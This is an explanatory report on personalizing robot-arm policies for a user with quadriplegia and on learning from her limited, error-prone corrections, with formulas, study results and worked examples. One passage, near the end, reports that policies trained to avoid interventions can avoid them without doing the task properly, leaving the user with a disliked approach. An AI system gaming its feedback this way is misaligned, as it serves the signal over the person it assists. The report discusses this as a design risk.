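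On a real robot, the benefit depended on how new the task was. Both policies had trained on cans of Coke, and each put drinks into a box in 10 of 10 attempts. Neither had trained on pants, and the video-guided policy folded them in 7 of 10 attempts while the ordinary one never did. The video-guided policy sorted workpieces in 2 of 10 attempts, and the ordinary one in none. Dana's aide could film herself fetching the tumbler in a minute or two. She would need to use one hand, because the arm has only one gripper. But a video doesn't record grip forces, so it may not help much with a tumbler that slips.

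Remote control records the robot's own movements. In Ferchau and colleagues' setup, the operator moves a 3D-printed copy of the arm, and the real arm follows. Their 800 recordings lasted about 25 seconds each, so 20 would take under ten minutes, plus the time to install the equipment and put the objects back after every attempt. Dana can't move such a copy. She could drive the arm with her head array, one direction at a time, but a policy trained to imitate those recordings would probably move in the same halting way.

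A good pretrained policy needs few demonstrations. In Chand and Villa Floran's study, π0.5 scored 75.0% with 25 demonstrations spread over ten short simulated tasks. Four other policies scored between 31% and 73% even with 50 demonstrations. However, the researchers reported the best-scoring saved version from each training run, and an engineer who can't test every version hundreds of times would probably end up with a worse one.

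*TANDEM* (Sahoo, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reduces the human work further by having a planning program do every step it can and a person do the rest by remote control.

If only the camera has moved, one demonstration may be enough. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Arithmetic*, fine-tune the policy once on a demonstration from the new camera position, and separately on a demonstration of the same task from the old position. They then combine the two changes in the weights, Δ:

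θ* = θ₀ + α (Δ_new − Δ_old)

where θ₀ is the original weights and α, which they set to 0.8, controls the strength of the adjustment. Both changes include how to do the task. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of that and leaves the adjustment for the camera. The full method also filters out noise, but in simulation this added only one percentage point.

On a real arm, a single demonstration of stacking a cube raised success at picking up a lemon from 33.3% to 91.7%, but success at stacking rose only from 16.7% to 41.7%. The method would help when Dana's camera post gets knocked in a doorway, but it needs a matching demonstration from before the knock, so whoever installs the arm should record one and keep it.

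The success rates below come from different robots and tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

| What the home supplies | Who could supply it for Dana | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| a scan of 20 to 30 minutes, plus a photograph and the dimensions of each object (Ye and colleagues) | her brother or an aide | 63.9% on 12 real pickup tasks |
| one first-person video of the task (Chen and colleagues) | an aide with a head-mounted camera | 72.5% on four new real tasks, 45.0% without the video |
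| 20 demonstrations per task, partly by a planner (Sahoo and colleagues) | a visiting engineer, or an aide after training | 60% on five tasks, 0% before |
| one demonstration after the camera moves (Kang and colleagues) | a visiting engineer, or an aide after training | 81.7% on five real tasks, 43.3% before |

The scan and the video are the easiest to get from people who already visit Dana, but somebody elsewhere still has to run the software and check the result for each.

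### Signs of overfitting

A policy overfits when it learns details of its examples that don't hold in general. Kang and colleagues saw this when they moved the camera in simulation and used ordinary fine-tuning to train π0.5 on one demonstration from each of five scenes. Average success over 40 tasks fell from 54.5% before fine-tuning to 31.5% after. The fine-tuned policy did much better on the demonstrated tasks than on the others. On the real arm, the same kind of training raised average success slightly, from 43.3% to 51.7%, so fine-tuning on this little data doesn't always do harm.

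A policy can also overfit to a room. Ye and colleagues tested their best office policy in a laboratory it had never seen, with the same three objects. It succeeded in 6 of 18 attempts on a black table that resembled the office surfaces, and in 4 of 18 on a yellow table that didn't. A policy whose first stage had covered all 101 scenes succeeded in 4 attempts on the black table and 5 on the yellow one. There were too few attempts to tell which policy works better in a new room, but both did far worse than in the office.

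They also found that a policy's success rate in the office fell from 40.0% to 15.0% after training on the conference room, and concluded that personalizing to the wrong scene is worse than not personalizing. Their other results are less clear. In the conference room, training on the office lowered one policy's success rate from 40.0% to 37.1% and left another's unchanged at 17.1%.

A policy fitted to Dana's kitchen could fail there after a small change in layout. *LIBERO-Plus* found that success fell sharply when target objects changed position, though new backgrounds mattered little, which suggests that the policies had partly learned places instead of objects. Suppose the tumbler stood to the left of the kettle in every demonstration, and one morning the aide leaves it on the right. If the policy had learned the tumbler's place, the arm would reach to the left of the kettle and close on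 nothing. If Dana parks her chair ten centimeters further from the counter than usual, the arm might stop ten centimeters short.

If changes in lighting were causing trouble, the robot would fail more at certain hours. A scan records the light of one half hour, so a copy of Dana's east-facing kitchen made at eight in the morning would have sun on the counter that is gone by the afternoon. The robot's wrist camera may help. In *LIBERO-Plus*, policies that used a wrist camera still worked fairly well under new lighting, while the success rates of those without one often fell by more than 60 percentage points.

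The most disruptive lighting is much worse for a policy than ordinary daylight. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes a search in simulation for the most disruptive spotlight. The spotlight it found cut one policy's success on a set of tasks from 84.0% to 1.6% and pushed its movements about 15 centimeters off course on average. Sunlight through a blind can also produce a bright patch that no demonstration contained, though it isn't designed to cause failures.

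The usual training curves don't show any of this. Kadam and Parsa fine-tuned OpenVLA, an openly available policy, for a real arm. The policy's error on the training data fell very quickly, but its outputs depended only weakly on the camera image and seemed to respond more to overall brightness than to the objects in view. Averages can also hide a problem. In *VLA-Retain* (2026), which measures the side effects of tuning a policy's vision, one policy's average success under new lighting across four sets of tasks barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.4%, but its success on one of those sets fell from 97.1% to 89.2%.

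A simple first check would be to move the tumbler, park the chair a little differently, and try the arm with the blind open and closed. An aide could do this in a few minutes, keeping Dana's face well out of the arm's reach.

### From campus rooms to Dana's kitchen

The 101 scans behind Splat2Act come from a university campus and include real kitchens and lounges, but nobody lives in them. In Dana's kitchen, the aide cooks while the arm is moving, the counter looks different by noon, and a new appliance such as a toaster makes the scan out of date. The Stretch can also drive itself into position, and the policy's commands include small base movements, but Dana's arm has to work from wherever she managed to park.

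The task was only to pick things up. A simulated attempt succeeded if the object ended up high enough above its starting point, so a tumbler tilted far enough to spill would have passed. The simulation had no person for the arm to touch. To generate demonstrations of bringing a straw to Dana's mouth, the simulator would need a model of how her head turns, moves when she coughs and slides to the right during the afternoon, as well as a scripted controller that approaches her comfortably, and a phone scan provides neither.

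The success rate is also too low for somebody who is alone for seven hours a day. If Dana asked for eight drinks a day at a 62.5% success rate, about three would fail before the cup left the counter. Another attempt would raise the rate to about 86% if the attempts were independent, but an error in locating the tumbler will probably happen again on the second try. If the first attempt knocks the tumbler onto the floor, she has to wait for the next aide.

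## Collecting corrections from a user with limited control

Dana's aide can scan the kitchen or film herself picking up the tumbler, but only Dana can tell that the straw came in too high. Dana also watches the arm work several times a day, but she can correct it only with three head pads and her voice.

### What each kind of correction demands

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Correction | Strength | Axes of control | Time | Speech | Can Dana give it? |
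|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pushing the arm | enough to reach the arm and move it | none | 1–2 seconds | none | no |
| taking over with a joystick or pads | little, but sustained | at least one, plus a way to switch | up to a minute | none | yes, slowly |
| a relative phrase, such as "a bit lower" | none | none | about 2 seconds | a few clear words | yes |
| pointing | little, by gaze or cursor | two | a few seconds | none | only with extra equipment |
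| choosing between two options | one press or word | one switch | two attempts to watch | optional | yes |
| a stop command | one press or word | one switch | under a second | one word or none | yes |

Many users cannot steer a robot arm with a joystick. In interviews and home visits for one project, Nanavati and colleagues found that most participants could control only one or two axes. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, tested a two-axis system on 24 wheelchair users at a trade fair. The system calculated a few likely directions of movement and showed them as arrows in smart glasses, and participants followed them using head movements, a joystick or buttons. All of them moved an object from a shelf to a basket. However, head control left two people stressed and physically tense, and of the 12 head-control users who also tried the buttons,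 only three preferred head control. Pressing a button occasionally would probably strain Dana's neck much less than steering with head movements for a minute.

### Taking over: DAgger and HG-DAgger

A takeover produces the most detailed data, because the person demonstrates the right movement from moment to moment. The standard methods address a weakness of imitation: a small error takes the robot somewhere no demonstration went, where it makes larger errors. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe two of them. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, works like this:

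1. An engineer trains a policy on demonstrations.
2. The robot runs the policy, and a computer records the situations it gets into.
3. An expert supplies the movement they would have made in those situations.
4. The engineer adds these labels to the data, retrains the policy and returns to step 2.

The robot doesn't necessarily carry out the expert's movements, so the expert gets little feedback on them. Labeling every movement is also slow. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) gives the example of a 30-second task with 20 movements a second, which needs 600 labels per attempt.

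HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, lets the person decide when to step in:

1. The robot runs the policy while the person watches.
2. When something goes wrong, the person takes control, steers until the robot is out of trouble and hands control back.
3. The computer stores the camera images and the person's commands from that stretch.
4. The engineer retrains the policy on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

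Pressing any of Dana's head pads stops the robot arm if it is moving, so she would have to stop it before taking over. She could then use the side pads to move the gripper back and forth along one axis, and the rear pad to switch axes. Lowering the straw by 2 centimeters might take one press to stop the arm, one or two to switch axes, and a second of holding a side pad. Software would have to cut the pauses from the recording, or the policy might learn to pause as well.

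Most of each recording still contains no correction. Some methods treat the robot's own movements in those parts as good examples, though they may only have been good enough that nobody stepped in. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, instead run later, better-trained versions of the policy on the old recordings and use the newest version's movement as the label wherever the versions roughly agree. Because the versions can all share an error, training also accepts movements near the label. On a real tomato-picking task, this raised success from 40% to 80% with the same human feedback. That would help a user who can give only a few corrections.

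### Pushing: learning what the person cares about

Robots usually treat a push as a disturbance and return to their planned path afterwards. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that a push is also information about how the robot should do the task. In a longer account, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe the person's wishes as a reward

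r = θ · φ

minus a penalty for the person's effort. Here φ is a list of features, each between 0 and 1, such as the cup's height and how upright it is. The weights θ express how much each feature matters, and the robot plans the path with the highest total reward. When someone pushes the arm, software bends the planned path ξ_R in the direction of the push to get a corrected path ξ_H, and updates the weights:

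θ_new = θ_old + α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets the size of the step.

For example, suppose a path has 10 points and a height of 50 centimeters above the counter counts as 1. The robot plans to carry the cup at 40 centimeters, so its height total is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The person pushes it down to 20 centimeters, for a total of 4. If α is 0.05 and the height weight was 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 + 0.05 × (4 − 8) = −0.1. Height now reduces the reward instead of increasing it, so the robot plans a lower path. Other features, such as distance from the counter, must keep the cup from going too low.

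Pushes are imprecise. If this push also tilts the cup and lowers its uprightness total from 10 to 8, the same formula lowers the uprightness weight by 0.1, and the robot becomes less careful about spilling. Losey and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that updates only the feature most closely related to the push. They ran two user studies on a type of Kinova arm that people mount on wheelchairs. Participants taught it the task and preferred an arm that learned from pushes.

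The formula needs only an original path and a corrected one, so it could work even though Dana can't push the arm. If she says "lower", software could shift the path down and compare the totals in the same way. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) infers the weights from a series of corrections, which might suit someone who can change only one direction at a time. But the method needs a planner whose features are listed in advance. A vision-language-action model has no such list, so the weights would apply only to movements planned outside it.

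### Phrases, pointing, choices and stops

Before "a bit lower" can change the arm's movement, software has to turn it into a number. The prototype by Xiao and Cossovich already converts whole requests into forms, checks step size, speed and reach against fixed limits, and logs each decision. A similar design could handle relative phrases:

1. A language model fills in what should move (the straw's stopping point), in which direction (down) and by how much (a little).
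2. A fixed table turns "a little" into 2 centimeters.
3. Software works out the direction in the room. "Right" should mean Dana's right, even if the arm's camera faces her.
4. Fixed rules check the new stopping point against the limits around her face.
5. The arm moves there and waits for Dana to accept it or correct it again.
6. If she accepts, the software saves the change, for instance from "2 centimeters right" to "2 centimeters right, 2 down".

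The correction "Slower near my face" would change a speed setting through the same steps. Training the policy's weights requires more information than a new stopping point. Software could adjust the end of a recorded movement so that it finishes 2 centimeters lower. However, the camera images would still show the old path, so this should work only for small changes.

Dana could point to a place or an object by selecting it in the camera image with an eye tracker or an on-screen cursor. A depth camera could convert the selected spot into a position in the room, and the stored example would pair the image with that position. She could also name an object aloud. The system in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) finds the object a user names and helps line up the arm.

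A choice between options A and B says only which is better. The usual model, which Zhu and colleagues also use in another form, is

P(A chosen over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is the total reward of each option. If A's reward is higher by 1, the person should choose it 73% of the time. Training adjusts R until the recorded choices become likely. Training a whole policy this way can take thousands of choices, but a single setting needs few. If the straw can stop at eight distances from 3 to 10 centimeters, and Dana always chooses the distance closer to her favorite, three choices are enough: 6 against 7, then 4 against 5 or 8 against 9, then the remaining two. That still means watching six approaches.

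A stop command doesn't indicate what the arm should have done. *RLIF* (2023) treats a person's intervention as a reward signal for reinforcement learning, so the method doesn't depend on how skillfully the person steers afterwards. A stop could count as a penalty in the same way, provided the log records why the user stopped the arm, since the reason may be unrelated to what the arm was doing, such as the doorbell ringing.

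### Updating the policy after every use

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy*, tested an arm that learns from joystick corrections after each attempt. The user indicates a direction in three dimensions with two small joysticks, and the policy turns this into a full movement of the gripper. If the policy's movement differs from the user's direction by more than 60 degrees, the arm pauses briefly. If the user keeps pushing the same way, the arm follows the user's direction and the software records a correction.

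After a correction, the software trains the policy on a straight line from where the arm's own movement began to where the user handed back control, rather than on the recorded movement. In one task, the arm had to fetch a cup from under a shelf that its training had not included. It rose into the shelf, and the user steered it back down. A policy that copied this recording would learn to go up and then down. Suppose the gripper starts 10 centimeters above the table, rises to 25, and ends at 12 after the user brings it down and forward. The new path rises only 2 centimeters as it moves forward. This assumes that nothing is in the way, so in a kitchen the software should also check the line for collisions.

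The initial policy learned from 50 simple simulated movements per task. Twenty people who had never steered a robot then used the arm to pour cereal and put a pill bottle in a drawer, four times each. Ten used the learning system, and ten used a version that never changed. Everyone also did the tasks by steering the arm without assistance.

With the learning system, average time fell from 92.1 to 47.9 seconds for the cereal and from 82.0 to 52.7 seconds for the pill bottle. On the last attempt, the learning group was significantly faster than the fixed-policy group, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain. Across all four attempts, the learning system was 13% faster than unassisted steering on the cereal and 51% faster on the pill bottle. In a separate test by one researcher, training on the raw recordings worked less well.

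Tao and colleagues don't report that any of the participants had a disability, and the system needs more input axes than Dana has. Its small policy also received object positions directly instead of camera images. Retraining a large policy after every drink would take far more computing. The straight-line repair could still work with her slow, one-axis corrections, because it ignores the route she took and keeps only the endpoint.

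### Getting more out of one or two axes

Another way to help is to change what the user's few commands do. Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, trained a network to compress each demonstrated arm movement a into one or two numbers, z, and a decoder to rebuild the movement:

â = φ(z, s)

Here φ is the decoder, not a list of features, and s is the arm's current state. Training minimizes the difference between a and â, and also discourages sudden large movements in response to small changes in z. After training, the user sets z with the joystick. The same push can tilt a cup when the arm is holding it over a bowl, and move the gripper when the gripper is empty.

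In a cooking test, 11 people each controlled the arm with both this method, which used one two-axis joystick, and the usual method, which used two joysticks and a switch. The new method was faster and took less joystick movement. It had learned from under 7 minutes of demonstrations in which researchers guided the arm by hand. Yet participants showed no clear preference, because some enjoyed the freedom of direct control. The arm also behaved erratically in situations the demonstrations hadn't covered. One participant accidentally turned it upside down and couldn't get it back to the task.

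A further trial, with one participant, is closer to what Dana needs. The arm reached for a bottle, a drill or a spray bottle by itself, and the participant pressed only left or right to choose the grip. For Dana, the aide could guide the arm through approaches from several heights and angles, and training could reduce the differences between them to one number. Pressing one side pad would then bring the straw in from lower down, and pressing the other would bring it in from higher up, with the cup's angle changing to match. The number she settles on would also serve as a record of her correction.

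Dana would need to know in advance what each pad does. Participants in the trade-fair study often weren't sure where the arm would go when they followed an arrow, especially if the movement curved or rotated. She should try the new controls with the arm well away from her face.

### Corrections that arrive late

A correction always arrives after the movement that prompted it. Dana has to notice the problem, decide to react and say the words, and then the software has to recognize them. Xiao and Cossovich's arm stopped in a fifth of a second, but that time is counted only from the end of the word "stop". Yang and colleagues' system, which a user with quadriplegia operated at home through muscle signals, adds 0.24 to 0.44 seconds because it waits for several readings to agree. Removing this wait would let through more accidental commands.

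Working out which earlier movement a correction refers to is called credit assignment. The error in position is the arm's speed multiplied by the delay:

error = speed × delay

Suppose the arm travels at 10 centimeters a second and passes too close to the kettle. Dana says "further away", but the command takes effect two seconds later, when the gripper is 20 centimeters past the kettle and over the sink. If the software applies her words to the current movement, the arm learns to avoid the sink. Worse, the movement past the kettle may go into the training data as a good example. For a policy that produces 50 movements a second in chunks of 25, her correction is four chunks late. Even if the arm moved at only 3 centimeters a second near her face, the error would be 6 centimeters.

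Delay can also make takeovers less useful, because a person who steps in late demonstrates how to recover from a mistake but not how to avoid it. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of delay by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data. Average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Marking every movement before a takeover as bad doesn't solve the problem, because some of those movements were fine.

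Their own method asks the expert to rate each takeover afterwards on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to one where it was already too late. It uses the ratings to compare stretches of movement that led to a takeover with stretches that didn't, and learns which movements to avoid. In a simulated highway task, 34% of drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. At a simulated intersection, the share fell only from 45% to 40%. The highway result required more than 2,200 takeovers. If Dana had eight drinks a day and corrected the arm once during each, she would need about nine months to make that many corrections.

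Avoiding the delay is easier. If the arm holds still when it asks for a correction, Dana can take as long as she likes to answer.

### When to ask, how often, and what to review later

Two good times for the arm to ask for corrections are when the straw is about 15 centimeters from Dana's mouth, before the final approach, and after the drink, when the cup is back on the counter. It shouldn't ask while she is drinking.

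A robot can also learn when to ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a program to predict when a person would want to take over, based on where the robot's movements differ from the person's. The robot asks when the predicted need is high, and less often as its policy improves. Dana's kitchen robot should still have a fixed limit on questions, perhaps one per drink, and she should be able to answer with a word or a press.

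The number of corrections depends on what has to change. Adjusting a stopping distance may take only one to three phrases. For precise placement, such as putting a marker into a narrow groove, *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes collecting about 8 to 10 attempts per task in which a person occasionally makes small corrections to a fixed policy's movements. The robot then practices on its own for two rounds. If Dana corrected two drinks a day, she would complete 8 to 10 attempts in four or five days. This would probably tire her less than a long series of paired choices, which Shankar and colleagues describe as very tiring for users with severe motor impairments.

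Some questions can wait until evening, when her brother is home. Zhu and colleagues note that experts can rate their delays after all the data has been collected. For Dana, the system could save the camera images and arm positions from at least the ten seconds before each correction, so that the clip includes the mistake. She could watch the clip at quarter speed and say "there" when the problem starts. If she is two seconds late again, the arm will have moved only 5 centimeters past that point, because two seconds of the clip show half a second of motion at 10 centimeters a second. She can then step back from there. She could also delete any correction she didn't mean to give.

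## Judging how far the user's corrections can be trusted

Dana can delete a correction she didn't mean to give, but only if she notices it. Software that learns from the remaining corrections needs an estimate of how often they are wrong. Even experienced operators give poor corrections. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, who supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. By the researchers' estimate, the person's movement was better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

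Dana's corrections can mislead the software in at least four ways:

- A random input error changes from one attempt to the next. Dana means to press the right pad, but a spasm turns her head and she presses the left one.
- A systematic error goes the same way every time. If the software measures "right" from the camera's side instead of Dana's, every "further right" moves the straw to her left.
- Some corrections don't fit through the input device. If the straw arrives at a bad angle and the software can change only position and speed, Dana may say "lower" because that is the closest option she has.
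- Some corrections never come, because Dana is tired, the moment has passed, or she no longer expects the arm to improve.

More data helps with random errors. It does little about the others, and can make the software more confident in a mistake.

### The noisy-choice model

Most methods that learn what a person wants assume that people usually choose better options over worse ones, but not always. The common formula is

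P(u) ∝ exp(β · R(u))

where u is what the person does and R(u) is how good the result is for them. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", since the probabilities of all the options must add up to 1. The number β is the rationality constant. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best option. The earlier formula for choosing between options A and B is the case β = 1. At β = 3, the person would pick an option that is better by 1 in 95% of choices instead of 73%.

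A single β fits Dana badly. The formula predicts that serious mistakes are rarer than slight ones, but a spasm presses whichever pad is in the way, however bad the result. For any β above 0, the formula also predicts that the best option is the most likely choice, so it can't describe a user whose commands usually come out reversed. And it assumes she is equally accurate about everything.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, relax that last assumption by giving each feature its own constant:

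P(τ) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

As with pushes, φᵢ is a feature such as the cup's height and θᵢ is its weight. The path the person demonstrates is τ, and βᵢ is how reliably they act on the feature. βᵢ and θᵢ appear in the formula only as a product. If that product is near zero, Dana may not care about the height, or she may care a great deal and be unable to control it, and we can't tell which from her corrections alone.

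The researchers' method finds a feature that varies a lot between demonstrations, names it, and asks the user for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. Twelve people tried this by guiding a real arm by hand. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of what the robot learned rose by 0.021 when it named the feature and fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance. The effect was small and depended on the software giving extra weight to the named feature. In the test, the robot also always named the right feature, which it wouldn't do in a real home. Still, Dana could answer "Does the height matter to you?" in one word, which is much less work than giving a new demonstration.

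### Intended and measured input

A model designed for assistive devices separates what the user meant from what the sensor registered. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, write it as

P(a | m) ∝ P(a) Σᵢ P(m | i) P(i | a)

where a is the movement the user wants, i is the input they intend to give, and m is the input the sensor measures. P(i | a) covers memory, since a user may forget which pad does what. P(m | i) covers the body and the device. P(a) is how likely the user is to want that movement at this point in the task.

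For example, suppose Dana's neck turns less easily to the right. When she means right, the sensor registers right 80% of the time and left 20%. When she means left, it registers left 98% of the time. If she is equally likely to want either, a "right" reading is correct 98% of the time but a "left" reading only 83%, a difference that one constant for both pads would hide.

Gopinath and colleagues tested the model with 10 people who steered a simulated object through a sip-and-puff switch. A hard breath changed the mode and a soft one moved the object. Participants first took two short tests, which measured whether they remembered the commands and whether the sensor registered what they tried to do. The system then used each person's results to detect unintended inputs, and either blocked them or replaced them with the likely intended ones. Participants were fastest and succeeded significantly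 more often when the system replaced inputs. They were slowest when it blocked them, slower even than with no help, probably because they had to work out which input the system would accept.

However, the system knew the ideal route in advance, which an arm in Dana's kitchen would not. A later version doesn't need to know the route because it intervenes only when a command would cause a collision. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall tested it with two people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, who used a sip-and-puff switch to move a cup from a shelf to a table. Each person made two attempts without help and two with it. With help, collisions fell from 2 to 0 for one person and from 11 to 0 for the other. But the second person completed the task in only one of the two attempts either way, and participants found the robot obstructive.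 One of the preliminary tests also confused the first person, which made the model of her errors unreliable.

The collision rule wouldn't help much with learning preferences. A command that drives the cup into a shelf is almost certainly a mistake, but "lower" and "higher" can both be safe even when Dana wants only one of them.

### Why data from uninjured volunteers isn't enough

A kitchen study by Nejati Javaremi and Argall gives some reason not to apply error rates measured on students to Dana. They worked with 8 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people, and checked how well signs of struggle that a computer can measure matched the difficulty participants reported.

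| Measure | Correlation with difficulty, spinal cord injury | Correlation with difficulty, uninjured |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mode switches | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Time to finish | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Smoothness of the gripper's path | −0.47 | −0.65 |
| Frequency of commands | 0.42 | 0.45 |

A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Most of the signs were weaker in the injured group, so software tuned on the uninjured group would probably misjudge when an injured user was having trouble. The two groups also differed in how smoothly the gripper moved and how hard they found the joystick to use.

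The commands depended much more on the device than on the injury. The number of mode switches and the smoothness of the input showed no clear difference between the groups. An error model for a head array could therefore start from anybody's data and then adjust to Dana's. However, the injured participants averaged 45 years old and the others 27, and seven of the eight injured participants were men, so age or sex may explain some of the differences. The study also measured steering, and people may make different errors when they correct a robot that moves by itself.

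### How much repetition proves

Suppose that 20% of Dana's presses go in the wrong direction at random, and that before she presses anything, she is equally likely to want the straw further left or further right. She presses right 80% of the time if she wants right and 20% of the time if she wants left, so after one press to the right, the odds that she wants right are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Each further press to the right multiplies the odds by four, so they rise to 16 to 1 (94%) after the second press and 64 to 1 (98.5%) after the third.

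This works only if the errors are independent. Suppose instead that Dana's presses are always accurate, but there is a 20% chance that the software has left and right reversed. One press to the right again gives 80% confidence, but a hundred presses give no more, because a reversed system would register the same presses.

Both faults can occur together. With 20% random errors and a 5% chance of reversal, three agreeing presses give 93.6% confidence, compared with 98.5% if reversal were impossible, and no number of presses can raise it above 95%. To exceed that limit, the system needs evidence that a reversal wouldn't affect. Dana could confirm the direction in words after seeing the straw move, or the aide could check which way it moved.

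Errors in the user's corrections can also be partly correlated. Three presses within ten seconds may all come from one spasm, and three corrections in one afternoon may all come from one slumped posture. Corrections on three different mornings are better evidence because they are less likely to share a cause.

### What silence means

Treating uncorrected movements as good examples, as some methods do, may be reasonable with an attentive engineer at the controls, but not with Dana.

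Suppose half of the arm's movements are bad, and Dana corrects 30% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. She then stays silent after 70% of the bad movements and 95% of the good ones. The chance that an uncorrected movement was bad is

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) = 42%

Dana's silence after a movement lowers the chance that it was bad only from 50% to 42%. If a supervisor corrected 95% of bad movements and, like Dana, 5% of good ones, silence would lower that chance to 5%. Dana's corrections are still useful, because each one raises the chance that the movement was bad to 86%.

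If Dana let the same movement pass ten times, the chance that it was bad would fall to about 5%, provided she decided each time whether to correct it. If she has given up on correcting the arm, the ten silences reflect one decision, so the last nine add no evidence about the movement.

The rates aren't fixed, either. *MILE* (2025) models the chance that a person steps in as a function of the effort required and what they expect the robot to do next. Correcting takes Dana a lot of effort, so she probably lets many small faults pass. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) cites the same group's earlier finding that people step in earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. Dana might therefore correct more good movements as the arm improves.

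A policy that learns only to avoid corrections can go badly wrong with such a user. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that methods of this kind, including RLIF, work well when a person's interventions are informative and get worse as they become less so. A policy can avoid interventions without doing the task properly. In Dana's kitchen, the arm could settle on an approach that she dislikes but is too tired to stop.

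### Showing what the robot intends

A user's silence is more informative if the user knows what the robot is about to do. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) had 25 people online and 10 in a laboratory guide a robot to one of several objects. In half of the trials, a screen showed the robot's estimate of how likely each object was to be the target. People gave fewer commands when they could see these estimates. The researchers conclude that people hand over control more readily when the robot is right and intervene more readily when it is wrong, though the reported statistics support the first claim more directly.

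They then changed the robot's model of the person to match. In the usual model, a command a costs the person effort ‖a‖, whatever the robot believes. In the new one, the cost is

b(θ) · ‖a‖

where b(θ) is the probability that the robot has displayed for the person's true goal θ. If the display already shows the right goal, further commands are wasted effort, so the robot can take silence as agreement. If it shows the wrong goal, b(θ) is small and effort costs little, so the model expects the person to object. In a second study, 12 people used significantly fewer inputs on three kitchen tasks with this model than with the display alone.

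The laboratory participants all came from a university community and used gamepads, which make objecting almost effortless. Correcting the arm would still take Dana a lot of effort, even when it was plainly wrong. A short announcement such as "stopping two centimeters lower" should still help. If it raised the share of bad movements she corrects from 30% to 70%, the chance that a movement she left uncorrected was bad would fall to 24% instead of 42%.

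### Corrections that no known preference explains

A robot that can represent only preferences about position will interpret every correction as a preference about position. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) address this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by estimating β for each correction instead of fixing it in advance. If no preference the robot can represent explains the correction well, the estimated β is low and the robot learns little from that correction.

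For a push on the arm, the estimate is

β̂ = k / ( 2λ ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) )

where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to mind effort. Suppose the robot knows only about the cup's height. A push straight down changes the height efficiently, so u is close to u* and β̂ is high. If the person twists the cup to keep it upright and happens to lower it slightly, most of the effort has nothing to do with height, and β̂ is low.

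The robot then updates its feature weights using Losey and colleagues' rule, but multiplies each change by p, the probability, given β̂, that the known features explain the correction. In the earlier example, a push changed the height weight from 0.1 to −0.1. If p were 0.1, the same push would lower the weight only to 0.08.

Twelve people tested the method on a real arm. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, the robot using the method ended up significantly closer to the desired behavior than one with a fixed β, and they noticed less unwanted learning. When the robot did have the feature, the two versions performed about equally well. The method prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction, but the robot still can't learn to keep the cup upright because it has no feature for that.

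The robot can also be confidently wrong about what a person wants. In another test, people demonstrated how to carry a cup of coffee while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot inferred that they cared about the laptop.

The formula treats wasted effort as a sign that the robot has misunderstood, but almost everything Dana does with a head array is inefficient compared with a push. Someone pushing the arm by hand could bring the straw lower and closer in one diagonal movement, while Dana has to move it along one axis, switch, and move it along the other. Software that compared her with the ideal push would keep discounting corrections that were clear. It should instead compare her with the easiest way to get the same result using her pads.

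Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might discard corrections it can't explain, while a robot working on a shared task could stop and ask. Asking seems better for Dana, because she has good reason to stop correcting the arm if it keeps ignoring her. For example, if her corrections move a stored position down on Monday, up on Tuesday and down again on Wednesday, the arm could ask whether something other than the position is wrong, and her brother or the therapist could look at the recordings with her.

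### What the remedies can and can't do

An error model fitted to Dana accounts for differences between her pads, but someone has to collect the data, and the model can go out of date over months or within a day as she tires. The software can reduce this work by learning from her replies. Whenever she rejects a change it thought she had requested, it logs an example of an error without a separate test.

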